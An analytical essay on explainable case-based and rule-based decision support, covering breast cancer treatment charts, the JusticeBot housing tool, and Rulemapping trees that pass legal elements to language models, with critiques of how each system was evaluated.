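Doctors who treat breast cancer choose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy and hormone therapy, often in combination. According to Lamy's seminar slides, *Intelligence artificielle explicable pour le cancer du sein* (2020), the specialists who meet to decide have about three minutes per patient. A case-based program can support its suggestion by showing similar past patients, but 5 to 50 records are far too many to read in that time.

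Lamy, Sekar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for breast cancer*, designed a chart that places the new patient at the centre of a target. Each similar patient is a dot whose colour shows the treatment received. The further a dot is from the centre, the less that patient resembles the new one. The program compares ages and tumour sizes numerically. For categories such as tumour type, it uses a formal hierarchy of medical terms, so two tumours with different names can count as related.

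Using a travel analogy, Lamy says that a picture is faster to read than text, aids learning and memory, and lets the user change route. But he considers a scatter plot limited because it does not explain how the patients are alike, so the interface adds a second chart, called rainbow boxes.

In this chart, each patient has a column. Each box represents a characteristic, such as an age range, and spans the columns of the patients who share it. A wider box means that more similar patients support the argument, and a taller box means that the characteristic is more informative about treatment. If the new patient has the characteristic, the box blends the colours of its columns; otherwise it is grey. The doctor can then judge which treatment suits the patient by seeing which colour dominates, and can disregard any box that seems medically irrelevant.

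Lamy and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that imitates the visual reasoning they expect from the doctor, whereas most designers start with an algorithm and look for a way to display it. When their algorithm makes the recommendation, the boxes show the comparison it used, which is an unusually direct way to make a display faithful. However, the program keeps only the two most common treatment classes among the similar patients and only the most informative characteristics, so the chart can omit a less common treatment.

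To check whether the displayed information was enough for good decisions, Lamy and colleagues ran the algorithm on three public datasets of 683, 830 and 286 patients. It was about as accurate as k-nearest neighbours, a standard method that takes a vote among the most similar cases. The tasks were to distinguish benign from malignant growths and to predict whether a cancer would return, not to choose a treatment. The tests also measured how well the algorithm, rather than a doctor, could use the information in the chart.

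There is less evidence from doctors. Lamy and colleagues also ran a small user study, in which medical experts found the approach interesting because the shared characteristics explained why the cases were similar. Lamy's slides report feedback from 11 clinicians, who gave its usefulness an average rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered it very useful for complex patients for whom the guidelines offer no clear recommendation, but found that the retrieved patients were sometimes quite different from the new one, which Lamy attributed to a shortage of cases.

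These two comments are in tension. Patients who fall outside the guidelines are likely to be unusual, and unusual patients have fewer close matches, so clinicians may most welcome the chart for the patients where its evidence is weakest. The ratings measure what the clinicians thought of the tool, but not whether they read it correctly or made better decisions with it. Lamy noted that doctors would need training and listed clinical validation as future work. He also pointed out that the program recommends what doctors prescribed in the past, which may not have been the best treatment.

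A later paper, *Hierarchical visual case-based reasoning for supporting breast cancer therapy*, describes a system in which the doctor first chooses a broad category of treatment and then an exact treatment within it. For example, a recommendation for surgery can lead to a second comparison that includes lumpectomy. This keeps each chart small, but choosing the wrong category would exclude the right treatment from the second comparison.

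### Four equal distances on a flat page

A road map can be accurate because towns lie on a surface that is almost flat at that scale, but patients and legal cases do not lie on such a surface. Suppose that four past cases each have a single factor, different in each case. Any two of them differ by exactly two factors, so all six distances between them are equal, which is impossible for four points on a flat map.

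Three of these cases fit on a page, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides 1 unit long. The fourth can't be placed on the page because it must be 1 unit from each corner, and the only point equally far from all three is the centre of the triangle, which is about 0.58 units from each. In three dimensions, the fourth point could sit above the page to form a pyramid with equal edges.

Software that draws such maps must therefore compromise. A common technique, multidimensional scaling, moves the dots to make the distances on the page match the true ones as closely as possible. For the four cases, a square gives a smaller total squared error than a triangle with a dot in the middle. The best square has sides of about 0.85 and diagonals of about 1.21, although every distance should be 1, so two pairs of cases look much less alike than the other four.

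The choice of which two pairs are distorted is arbitrary. The four cases can be arranged around the square in three ways, each with different pairs on the diagonals, and all three have the same error. A reader who saw only one of these maps might look for a legal or medical reason why those cases were far apart, but there is none.

Lamy and colleagues use a version of multidimensional scaling that fixes each past patient's distance from the new patient at its true value and adjusts only the angle around the centre. This keeps the distances that matter most to the doctor exact and confines the error to the distances between past patients.

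Suppose the new patient and three past patients are all 1 unit apart. With the new patient at the centre, the other three correctly lie on a circle of radius 1. If the program puts the first and second 60 degrees apart on the circle, and the second and third 60 degrees apart, the distances within those two pairs are also correct. But the first and third are then 120 degrees apart, which makes the distance between them 1.73 units instead of 1. A doctor can rely on each dot's distance from the centre but shouldn't infer much from the gaps between dots or from an apparent cluster.

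A caption could explain this. The rainbow boxes help in another way, because they show each past patient's similarity to the new patient by column width, which doesn't require a position on a plane. They can also highlight differences. In the trade-secret example, precedent B's promise of confidentiality would be a grey box because the new case lacks it. The grey would not show which side the difference helps, so the reader would still have to work out that B is open to challenge and A is not.

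None of these remedies corrects a poor measure of similarity. JusticeBot, a tool for tenants and landlords, selects past cases for a particular legal question instead of relying on one overall distance. Some neural networks learn their measure of similarity from data, which makes it harder for a reader to examine.

### Precedents as moves in an argument

Another approach presents past cases as moves in an argument, as HYPO's three turns did, and gives them no position on a map. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) belongs to a branch of this work based on abstract argumentation, in which cases with different outcomes can defeat one another.

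Suppose that, in the heating grant example, the program refuses a claim unless a precedent supports payment. It has two relevant precedents. The council paid one claimant of pension age with a low income, and refused another who also had large savings. The program ignores any precedent with a feature that the new claim lacks. Among the rest, a more specific precedent defeats a less specific one with the opposite outcome.

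Nora is of pension age and has a low income, so the first precedent defeats the default refusal. The second doesn't apply because she has no large savings, and the program pays her. The second precedent does apply to the claimant with £500,000, so it defeats the first and the refusal stands. The program reaches its result through this exchange, so showing the exchange to the claimant as an explanation leaves out little of the computation and lets the claimant see which fact to dispute.

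The drawback is that somebody must first prepare the cases, deciding, for example, that £6,000 is not "large savings" or that a series of emails amounts to a disclosure. Branting (2020) writes in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* that early systems combining rules and cases produced impressive explanations, but were impractical for large collections of text because people had to encode the facts by hand. He proposes that one model identify legally meaningful features in the text and a second, transparent model use those features to predict the decision. The user could then inspect the features, although an error in the first model would carry over into an otherwise clear explanation.

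*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models to argue from past cases that nobody has broken down into factors. This could remove much of the manual work, but readers would lose the list of factors that let them check by hand that precedent A compelled the result and B did not. A fluent comparison of two judgments can replace that list only if the reader can see which facts the model treated as differences and which side it counted them for.

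Little is known about how much of this a person without a lawyer could use. Branting found a serious shortage of studies on what people who represent themselves in court need from such systems, and called the existing knowledge anecdotal.

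## JusticeBot: rules and precedents for tenants and landlords

JusticeBot is a free web tool for people in Quebec with a housing dispute who may not have a lawyer. Researchers at the Université de Montréal built it with the province's housing tribunal and opened it to the public in July 2021. In 2021–2022 the tribunal received almost 64,000 claims and 930,000 phone calls.

JusticeBot uses rules to choose its questions and precedents to help users answer them. It asks users how they think a judge would see their situation, and shows them what follows if they are right. It makes no prediction of its own because an earlier model had trouble predicting new cases (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023). Westermann, Benyekhlef and two colleagues had trained that model on facts that annotators had marked in past judgments.

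### A landlord whose tenant is often late

Article 1971 of Quebec's Civil Code gives a landlord two grounds for ending a lease over late rent. Either the tenant is more than three weeks late, or the tenant is frequently late and the landlord suffers serious prejudice (harm) as a result. Anyone can apply the first ground by counting days. The second uses the word "frequently", which the Code doesn't define. It is an open-textured term, meaning one that takes judgement to apply.

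Suppose Marc has a tenant who often pays late but always pays in the end. He reads on the opening screen that JusticeBot gives legal information, not legal advice. He selects "landlord" and picks unpaid rent from a list of problems. The next question is whether the tenant is currently late. Marc answers no, so the tool skips the three-week limit.

JusticeBot then asks whether the tenant is frequently late. Alongside the question, it shows up to five summaries of cases in which a judge found the lateness frequent and up to five in which a judge did not. In one case, a tenant had been late 7 times in 12 months, which the judge considered frequent. In another, 2 late payments in 3 months were not enough. Marc can also open the full judgments. He compares the summaries with his own records and answers yes. He also answers yes to the next question, whether the lateness caused him serious prejudice.

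On the analysis screen, Marc reads that he may have the right to end the lease and sees the outcomes of similar cases. Some judges ended the lease, while others instead ordered the tenant to pay on the first of each month in future, as article 1973 allows. The last screen lists possible next steps, such as settling, speaking to a lawyer or filing a claim.

Marc's earlier answers stay on the screen, and he can click any of them to change it. If he changes his answer about prejudice to "no", he learns that he can't end the lease on this ground. He can find out which answers mattered this way, but he has to be careful. In his doctoral thesis on the tool, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Increase Access to Justice*, Westermann (2023) draws a version of article 1971 in which a "no" to the three-week question leads to the question about frequent lateness. A landlord who has both grounds could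 change the first answer, reach the same result through the second question, and wrongly conclude that the three-week delay made no difference.

### The graph behind the screens

Marc's session is a walk through a graph with two kinds of block. A question block (Westermann and Benyekhlef call it a criterion block) holds one legal test, with a plain-language explanation, the possible answers and any case summaries. A conclusion block holds a legal consequence, the reason for it and the outcomes of past cases. Arrows connect the blocks and never form a loop. The software follows three instructions:

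1. At a question block, show the question and follow the arrow from the user's answer.
2. At a conclusion block, store the conclusion for the analysis screen and move on.
3. When no block remains, show everything stored.

This is much simpler than MYCIN's backward chaining. As Westermann points out, the drawing is the program, so an expert who moves an arrow changes what the tool does. The expert can also see from the drawing which screens any set of answers will produce. Marc sees only one question at a time, a progress bar and his past answers, not the drawing.

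Legal experts draw the graph in JusticeCreator, an editor that requires no programming. They start from the statute and then read judgments to see which steps judges take. For late rent, the judgments closely match the statute. For bedbugs, the statute sets only general rules on liability, but judges also ask whether the landlord acted quickly and whether the tenant cooperated, so the experts add those steps to the graph.

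Each judgment follows one path through the graph. If a judgment doesn't fit, a block may be missing, or the judgment may just be unusual. Westermann imagines a tenant who says he paid late because the landlord had stolen his money. The experts add such a defence only if it comes up often, so a tenant with an uncommon defence won't learn from the graph that the defence exists.

JusticeCreator helps experts find suitable judgments by searching about 1.8 million sentences from decisions made from 2017 to 2020 and returning the 100 closest in meaning to the question. The expert reads the promising cases and summarises what the judge decided on that legal test and which facts were decisive. An expert can summarise the same judgment for several questions.

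Westermann and Benyekhlef count 127 criterion blocks and 146 conclusion blocks in the published tool. According to Westermann, 46 of the questions have case summaries. There are 157 summaries in all, an average of 3.4 per question, so few questions can come near the limit of five cases each way. Many questions don't need any, such as whether the user is a landlord or a tenant.

### When a past case counts as similar

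HYPO ranked past cases by the legally relevant aspects they shared with the new one. JusticeBot instead compares cases by the judge's reasoning. Westermann and Benyekhlef consider a past case similar if the judge found that it met the same legal tests the user expects a judge to find met now. For Marc, the similar cases are those in which the judge found both frequent lateness and serious prejudice.

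The thesis shows that the program's test is looser. Each conclusion block has its own list of outcomes, which the tool shows to any user who passes through the block. Westermann considered requiring the same answer to every question, or the same complete set of conclusions, but thought either requirement would exclude useful cases. For example, a judge can order both a tenant who is two weeks late and one who is five weeks late to pay what they owe. An earlier order of that kind is therefore relevant to both, even though only the second tenant has passed the three-week limit.

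The looser test can also produce odd matches. Suppose Marc says his tenant is frequently late but he has suffered no serious prejudice. He reaches the block for landlords who can't end the lease on this ground. A landlord whose tenant was late only twice in seven months reaches the same block, because the judge in that case found the lateness infrequent. JusticeBot would show Marc this case as similar, although it was decided on whether the lateness was frequent, and Marc and the judge answered that question differently. The outcome is the right one for him, but the list gives outcomes without the judges' reasons, so he would have to open the judgment to discover the difference.

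### A true record of a guess

When Marc answers "yes" to frequent lateness, he is predicting what a judge would decide, whereas MYCIN's "You said so" usually referred to a laboratory result that the doctor had seen. JusticeBot records Marc's answers exactly and draws the correct conclusion from them, so the path he sees accurately shows how the program reached its conclusion, but that conclusion may still be wrong about what the tribunal would decide.

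The summaries help Marc less than they seem to. Lateness was frequent for the tenant who paid late in seven of 12 months (58%), but not for the tenant who paid late in two of three (67%). The judge may have wanted a longer record or more late payments, but the summaries don't show which. If Marc's tenant has been late in four of the past six months, that is more late payments than in the second case and fewer than in the first, so neither precedent settles the matter *a fortiori*.

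A wrong guess also affects the outcomes Marc sees. The analysis screen shows cases that reached the conclusion his answers led to, so it leaves out landlords who claimed frequent lateness but failed to prove it. Suppose 100 landlords answer yes to both questions and go to the tribunal. Judges agree about the lateness in 60 cases, agree about the prejudice as well in 30 of those, and end the lease in 21 of those 30. Past cases at this block resemble the 30, in which judges end the lease 70% of the time. A landlord who took 70% as his own chance of success would greatly overestimate it, because only 21 of the 100 succeed.

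Westermann and Benyekhlef accept that users who predict wrongly can get inaccurate information, and call this a deliberate trade-off. They argue that users still benefit from learning their possible next steps. This is a reasonable defence, since a landlord who has never heard of article 1971 at least learns that he may have to prove serious prejudice. But they don't compare users' answers with the tribunal's later decisions, so it is unclear how often the predictions are right.

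### Five cases each way

Suppose judges have considered frequent lateness in 100 cases and found it in 90. JusticeBot would show up to five cases where they found it and up to five where they did not. It would show the same balance if they had found it in only 10. A reader cannot tell these two situations apart, and could easily take five cases on each side to mean an even chance.

If the experts picked the cases at random, each of the 10 rarer cases would have a 1 in 2 chance of appearing on the screen, and each of the 90 common ones a 1 in 18 chance. A case with the rarer result would be nine times as likely to appear as one with the common result.

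The experts choose the cases deliberately. Westermann recommends ordinary cases over landmark ones, with varied facts and a judge who explains the finding. Varied facts make sense if the aim is to show the limits of a legal test, because five nearly identical cases would waste the reader's time. He considers a case less useful when the judge merely confirms that a test is met, as may happen when the answer is obvious or both sides agree. But leaving out such cases may make the law look more uncertain than it is.

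A count beside the examples, such as "judges found lateness frequent in 90 of 100 decisions", would correct the impression of an even split. The graph can't supply this number, because experts enter only the cases they select. Somebody would have to go through all the relevant judgments or a random sample. Even then, the count would cover only disputes that reached a judge, and landlords with weak claims may never file. Marc would still learn more from it than from two columns of equal length.

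The outcomes on the analysis screen have a similar weakness. According to the thesis, there are 165 of them across 44 conclusion blocks, an average of fewer than four per block. Marc can see from them that a judge may order punctual payment instead of ending the lease, but there are far too few to show how often that happens.

### Who used it, and what they thought

By 5 May 2023, people had used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times, and almost 90% of them came from the tribunal's own website. In the preceding 60 days, 65% of users were tenants and 35% were landlords, and 52% of each group chose "Other" instead of one of the listed problems. Westermann reports that in the year to September 2022, 9,924 users reached either the analysis screen or a notice that JusticeBot didn't cover their problem, and 67.6% of them got the notice.

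Westermann and Benyekhlef suggest that these people lose little, because they spend an average of 30 seconds on the site. But in Westermann's breakdown for the summer of 2022, 30 seconds was the average for people who left without reaching either screen, while those who reached the notice had spent 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

Only 35 people completed the survey at the end, fewer than one for every 500 uses. Of these, 22 said that JusticeBot gave them the information they needed to understand their situation, and 31 would recommend it. In an earlier count of 28 replies, 18 people said the precedents helped them answer the questions, but only 11 found them relevant to their own situation. That is a poor result for the part of the tool that is supposed to explain the word "frequently". The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and people who choose to fill in a survey may not be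 typical users. The survey also did not test whether users had understood the law correctly.

The Cyberjustice Laboratory, the university group that developed JusticeBot, updated its *JusticeBot* page in April 2026. The page still describes the tool as focused on landlords and tenants. It also describes JusticeBot+, which adds dictation, recognition of images such as photographs of damage, and a search that doesn't require legal vocabulary. The page gives no usage figures or test results for either version. It dates the launch to July 2020, which is probably a mistake, because the thesis cites press coverage of the launch from July 2021.

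### Matching a story to a path

Users who chose "Other" could describe their problem in their own words. When the researchers read these descriptions, they found that JusticeBot already covered many of the problems, but the users had not recognised their situation in the list. For example, a tenant who wakes up cold may not think of this as a landlord's breach of duty.

In *Narratives to Legal Issues with Language Models*, Westermann, Meeùs and colleagues added a text box to deal with this. They wrote three to nine example descriptions for each legal issue, such as "I need to wear a jacket indoors" for a heating problem. A language model converts each example and the user's text into lists of 512 numbers that represent their meaning. The program then finds the examples nearest to the user's text and suggests up to three issues. This is the same retrieval by similarity that found Nora's nearest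 past claim, except that the model learned its measure of distance from large amounts of text.

When the system had only the researchers' own examples, its three suggestions included the right issue for 54.8% of real users' descriptions, but for only about a third of those about bedbugs. When the researchers added descriptions from other users, the right issue came first in 74.5% of cases and was among the top three in 93.5%. Real users' descriptions were about twice as long as the researchers' examples and probably covered a wider range of situations.

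The 93.5% figure applies only to problems that the system covers. A person with any other problem would still get suggestions, but they would all be irrelevant. Westermann and colleagues rely on the user to notice this. Each suggestion comes with a sentence about the facts, so a tenant who types "I am cold" sees "You may have issues with heating or insulation" before choosing a path.

The sentence is a useful check because the tenant knows whether it is true, but it is less useful as an explanation of the match. The researchers wrote it in advance for a group of examples, so it doesn't show which example was nearest or how close the other issues came. A tenant can reject a wrong suggestion but can't find out what in the description led to it.

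### Legal paths for vehicles

Drawing a graph for every area of law takes time, and language models may reduce the work. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, which Westermann co-wrote, describes an experiment in which Janatian and colleagues asked GPT-4 to turn 40 articles of legislation into paths for JusticeCreator. For 60% of the articles, the researchers considered GPT-4's path equal to a human one or preferred it. In 90% of cases, they thought its path was perfect or needed only slight changes. An expert still has to find those changes, because the software will follow a wrong arrow if it is left in.

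The 2024 paper proposes using such paths in autonomous cars, so that a car sold in several countries could check the local law. Its example is section 38750(b) of the California Vehicle Code, which permits tests on public roads under certain conditions. The driver must have the right licence, sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over at once. The manufacturer must have 5 million dollars of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. A language model would draft the path, an expert would probably check it, and the car would work through the questions itself.

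A car has no user who can guess how a judge would see the facts, so the proposal replaces the guess with a probability. Suppose the car first estimates a 30% chance that it is on a public road. It then consults map data, which it considers four times as likely if the road is public (0.8 against 0.2). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.632.

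Information from the car's sensors, with values of 0.55 and 0.45, raises this to 67.7%. Since the result is above 50%, the car treats the condition as met and moves to the next one.

The paper calls this reasoning fully transparent, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but the inputs are harder to judge. The sensor values began at 0.1 and 0.9, which was strong evidence against a public road. The car then read one road sign, added 1 to the first value and rescaled the pair to 0.55 and 0.45. A driver who sees only the final probability would not know that this one sign had raised it from 16% to 68%.

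In the paper's sample explanation, the car reports that it didn't start because there was a 63.16% chance that it was on a public road. That is the figure from before the sensor evidence. A more basic fault is that the California rule allows tests on public roads when the other conditions hold, so being on one is no reason to refuse to start. The driver needs to know which condition failed, such as the licence or the insurance.

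The proposal is a sketch that hasn't been tried in a vehicle, and its calculation covers only the public-road question. Whether a driver is "capable of taking over immediate manual control" would be much harder to determine. Like "frequently late", it needs judgement, because a sensor that detects somebody in the seat doesn't show whether that person could react in time.

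## Rulemapping: a statute drawn as a tree, with a language model at its ends

JusticeBot lets the user decide whether an open-textured term such as "frequently" applies. Rulemapping, a German method for drawing a statute as a tree, can pass such terms to a language model and combine the model's answers using fixed rules. A reader can see the whole tree at once, with an answer at the end of each branch.

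### Earlier drawings of statutes

In 1983, computer scientists at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. The group drew the Act as and/or graphs, as Sergot, Sadri and colleagues explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). Each conclusion branches either into conditions that must all hold or into alternatives, any one of which is enough. The top graph shows six routes to citizenship, including birth, adoption and descent.

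The program chained backwards and answered WHY and HOW questions, much as MYCIN did. It assumed that vague terms applied and stated the assumption, concluding, for example, that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". The reader can therefore see what remains undecided. A user could answer the question instead, but COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an independent assessment, warns that users may understand a vague term differently from the courts. It adds that the program contains no case law.

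Abandoned babies caused a subtler problem. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats anything it can't prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program can't prove that either qualifies, so it would conclude that neither does and deny the baby citizenship, the opposite of what the Act requires. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user for the negative facts only after someone has identified both parents. Their graph states the condition correctly, but readers could not have told from the graph whether the program applied it correctly.

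The group tested the program on only a few cases and never meant it to become a working system. It had about 150 rules, and the group estimated that the whole Act would need about 500.

A later method, Lawmaps, draws statutes and lawyers' procedures as flowcharts. McLachlan, Kyrimi and colleagues (*Lawmaps*, 2022) adapted it from charts of medical treatment and wanted the general public to be able to follow the flowcharts. They restate a section of a statute in plain language, reduce it to a logical formula, and then draw the chart, with notes citing the legislation and case law.

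Mistakes can enter between these steps. One of their examples is section 24C of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1954, which sets the rent a business tenant pays while waiting for a new tenancy to begin. This interim rent equals the opening rent of the new tenancy unless the landlord or the tenant satisfies the court that the proper figure would be substantially different. The plain-language version correctly refers the exception to the court, but the formula gives the ordinary rent. So does a simulated circuit diagram based on the formula, in which the satisfied conditions light up in blue and lead to the wrong rent. The error is probably a copying slip, because the formula has the same shape as one in their seat-belt example, where the letters for the two outcomes are the other way round.

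### From the leaves to the root

Courts, law firms and public agencies in Germany have used Rulemapping for more than two decades, as von Cossel reports in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026). To draw a Rulemap, a person starts with a legal question, called the root, and splits it into smaller questions until none needs splitting further. These last questions are called the leaves.

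Every leaf gets the answer true or false. An AND node is true if everything below it is true, and an OR node is true if at least one thing below it is. NOT reverses an answer. The software works from the leaves up to the root, whereas the reader of a flowchart starts at the entry point and follows one route. For the heating-grant claimant whose income and savings were both too high, a Rulemap would therefore mark both conditions as failed, not just the first one tested.

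Von Cossel's main example is section 130(1) no. 1 of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred, which carries a prison sentence of three months to five years. A statement is punishable under it if all three of these elements are present:

1. An attacking action: the statement incites hatred (*H*) or calls for violent or arbitrary measures (*V*).
2. Suitability for disturbing the public peace (*D*).
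3. A protected target: a national, racial, religious or ethnic group (*G*), a section of the population (*S*), or an individual attacked for belonging to one of these (*I*).

With ∧ for AND and ∨ for OR, the tree is

punishable = (*H* ∨ *V*) ∧ *D* ∧ (*G* ∨ *S* ∨ *I*).

Von Cossel applies it to a social media post that calls Germans "potatoes", a derogatory slang term, and demands that they be wiped out and replaced. The post calls for violence, so *V* is true and the first element is present. Germans are a national group, so *G* is true. They also count as a section of the population because they make up only about 90% of the country's residents, so *S* is true. The third element is therefore present.

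The post does not meet the second element. Von Cossel follows a legal commentary in holding that a disturbance of the public peace requires a realistic threat of exclusion, which a demographic majority does not face. *D* is therefore false, and the post is not punishable under this provision even though it meets the other two elements. This single "no" is a sufficient reason for the result because nothing else in the tree could change it.

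Von Cossel calls this a contested case, and the map is useful because it shows that the whole dispute is about whether an attack on a majority can disturb the public peace. Somebody who wants the post's author prosecuted doesn't need to argue that the words were violent or that Germans are a protected group.

### A language model at the leaves

In the newer version of Rulemapping, the author of the map decides how the software should answer each leaf. Ordinary code can compare two dates to work out whether a time limit has passed. A language model handles leaves that call for judgement or reading free text, which can be every leaf when the case concerns a social media post.

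For each of these leaves, a legal expert writes a short note on what the element means, based on court decisions and commentaries. The model receives the post and the note and must reply yes or no. The software checks that the reply is one of the two and then passes it up the tree. When a court changes the meaning of an element, the expert rewrites only the note for that leaf.

The displayed result therefore has to follow from the displayed answers. If the map shows "no" beside the public peace element, the model can't still classify the post as punishable on the ground that it is repulsive. A model that writes a legal opinion in free text can do that, since nothing forces its verdict to match its findings on the elements.

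The map accurately shows how the answers at the leaves combine into a decision, but it doesn't show how the model reached each answer. A "no" at the public-peace leaf would look the same whether the model followed the expert's reasoning about majorities, took the post for a joke, or missed that "potatoes" meant people. A designer could add the model's written reasons, though these may not describe how it reached the answer.

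The expert's note also affects the result. In the potato example, an expert who thought attacks on a majority could disturb the public peace would write a different note, and the same post might become punishable. Von Cossel acknowledges that the method moves bias into the construction of the tree and the choice of context rather than removing it. The tree without the notes shows a reader only part of what the designer decided.

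### 868 posts and six models

In May 2026, von Cossel published a test of the method on an existing collection of 1,000 German social media posts. Two paid lay annotators had answered 15 questions about the legal elements of each post, and a fixed formula had turned their answers into a label of punishable or not punishable. The main test used the 868 posts on which the annotators agreed.

A legal researcher with no special knowledge of section 130 built the map, which was slightly more detailed than the one above. Building it took about three hours, and refining it on some 50 other posts took another four to five. Von Cossel compared the tree with a single prompt that gave the model the statute, the definitions and the logic in words and asked it to reason step by step.

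Precision is the share of flagged posts that are punishable according to the reference labels. Recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flags.

| Model | Precision with tree | Recall with tree | Precision with prompt alone | Recall with prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% | 89% | 49% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 84% | 34% | 99% |
| o1 | 80% | 82% | 36% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75% | 50% | 37% | 94% |
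| GPT-5 mini | 73% | 14% | 29% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% | 91% | 37% | 93% |

The tree raised precision for every model. With the prompt alone, models tended to flag anything offensive. Most of the systems without a tree flagged posts about Holocaust denial, which a different subsection covers, although their instructions limited them to section 130(1). Asking about each element separately kept the models closer to the offence they were meant to assess.

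The study's summary reports a precision of 80–86% and a recall of 82–89% "across diverse LLMs", but those ranges cover only the first three models in the table. Across all six, precision ranged from 48% to 86% and recall from 14% to 91%. Even with the tree, DeepSeek V3 still flagged too many posts, while GPT-5 mini missed six out of every seven punishable ones. The same tree can therefore be lenient or severe depending on which model answers the questions at its leaves, and readers can't tell which from the drawing.

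Only Mistral Large improved on both measures. With the tree, GPT-4o wrongly flagged far fewer posts as punishable but missed 16% of the punishable ones, against 1% with the prompt alone. Von Cossel suggests screening large numbers of posts with a prompt, then checking the flagged posts with the tree before an expert reviews them. That would save the expert time, but the expert might never see a punishable post that the tree rejected.

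The test conditions probably made the task easier. The test left out the 132 posts on which the annotators disagreed, which removed many of the cases where an open-textured term was hard to apply. The reference labels were also made by using fixed logic to combine answers about separate elements, as a Rulemap does, and this may have favoured the tree over a free-form verdict.

Performance was worse on a further sample of 102 posts, which a legal expert had labelled and which included harder cases. GPT-4o with the tree had the best precision, at 62%. It found eight of the nine punishable posts and wrongly flagged five others. With the prompt alone, it found all nine but wrongly flagged 22. Since only nine posts were punishable, finding or missing a single one changes recall by 11 percentage points, so the sample is too small to show which model is best.

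Accuracy is a poor measure here. GPT-5 mini found none of the nine and wrongly flagged one harmless post, yet it was right about 92 of the 102 posts, or 90%. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 91%.

Von Cossel is affiliated with both the Rulemapping Group and a Max Planck Institute, and the experiments used a proprietary commercial version of the method. The study's published files include the label each system gave each post, so others can check the scores. A replication by people with no stake in the method would still be valuable.

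The study also didn't test whether anyone could understand the map. There is little evidence on how well people understand legal diagrams in general. McLachlan and Webley (2021), in *Visualisation of law and legal Process*, screened 574 articles and found 71 with a relevant diagram, but only three with diagrams of legislation. They mention a few small evaluations in which diagrams combined with plain language helped people without lawyers understand the law and raise valid arguments. They also cite medical research in which doctors performed worst with the type of graphic they liked best, so asking readers whether they like a Rulemap would not be enough. A better test would give them a completed map and ask which answer would have to change to alter the result.

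### How one wrong leaf spreads

Suppose that a tree has three required leaves, and that the model recognises each element 95% of the time when it is present. If its errors are independent, it recognises all three in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

of punishable posts, or about 86%. Each leaf misses one case in 20, but the tree misses one in seven. With ten required leaves, it would miss about 40%.

Errors at different leaves are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same model answers all of them. If it misreads a sarcastic post, it may get every leaf wrong. If it misjudged the same 5% of posts at all three leaves, the tree would still catch 95%. If it misjudged a different 5% at each leaf, with no overlap, the tree would catch 85%. The 86% figure is therefore close to the worst case for leaves of this quality.

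Requiring several elements also reduces false alarms. Suppose the model marks an absent element as present 10% of the time. The tree then flags a post that lacks one of the three elements about 9% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1), and a post that lacks two only about 1% of the time. Many offensive posts probably lack more than one element, which would help explain the higher precision in the study.

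OR nodes have the opposite effect. Section 130 lists three kinds of protected target. If the model wrongly accepts each of them 10% of the time, it finds at least one in 27% of posts that have none (1 − 0.9³). A designer who splits a concept into more alternatives, perhaps to make the map clearer, also gives the model more chances to accept one by mistake.

Von Cossel describes the strictness as deliberate, because it ensures that the system never skips a required element. But it also means that one wrong "no" at a required leaf defeats the whole classification, however clear the other answers are. GPT-5 mini's recall of 14% could result from three required leaves if the model recognised each element only 52% of the time, or from a single leaf that it almost never accepted. The overall score doesn't show which happened, but someone could find out by looking through the leaf answers, then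 rewrite the note for the leaf at fault.

The final result can also be correct when the model's answer at a leaf is wrong. If the model decided that Germans were not a protected group, the potato post would still be classified as not punishable, but the map would show a false reason. The study's scores compare only the final labels, so they don't show how often this happened. The annotators also labelled the individual elements, so comparing the answers leaf by leaf looks feasible. For a display meant to explain decisions, that test would be more important than comparing final labels, because a person who wants to appeal will argue about the leaf that the map marks as decisive.

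### Contradictions and missing facts

A model at a leaf has to answer yes or no even when the post doesn't contain enough information. In *A decision-support system applied to Law*, Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can leave a question undecided. They built it at the University of Toulouse to help police forces check whether European law allows them to share personal data. An officer enters the facts in a form, and the program tests them against rules that permit, require or prohibit an action, or make it optional.

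If the satisfied rules agree, the officer gets the result and the legal provisions behind it. If one permits the action and another prohibits it, the program reports a contradiction, names the rules and prompts the officer to choose which should prevail. It stores the answer as a temporary rule until an expert has reviewed it. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from mistakes in the rule base, such as a missing exception, so reporting them is useful. But an officer who wants the data may not be the right person to choose between the rules, even temporarily.

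If some rules apply to the situation but the facts satisfy none of them, the program looks for what is missing. The paper's example is Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, on sensitive data such as health records or political opinions. Police may process such data only if this is strictly necessary and safeguards protect the person's rights. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect somebody's vital interests, or involve data that the person has made public.

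The program turns each applicable rule into a decision tree and follows it to the first unmet condition. The improved version then sets that condition aside, tests the rest of the rule and repeats this until nothing else fails, so it can request all the missing information at once. A simple version would stop at the first unmet condition and request only that answer, such as whether the processing is necessary. Once the officer had answered, a second run might show that a legal basis was also needed.

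Counting all the unmet conditions also gives a better idea of which rule came closest to being satisfied. The simple version measures how far down the tree the facts got, so it ranks a rule that fails only on its first condition below one that fails on its last three.

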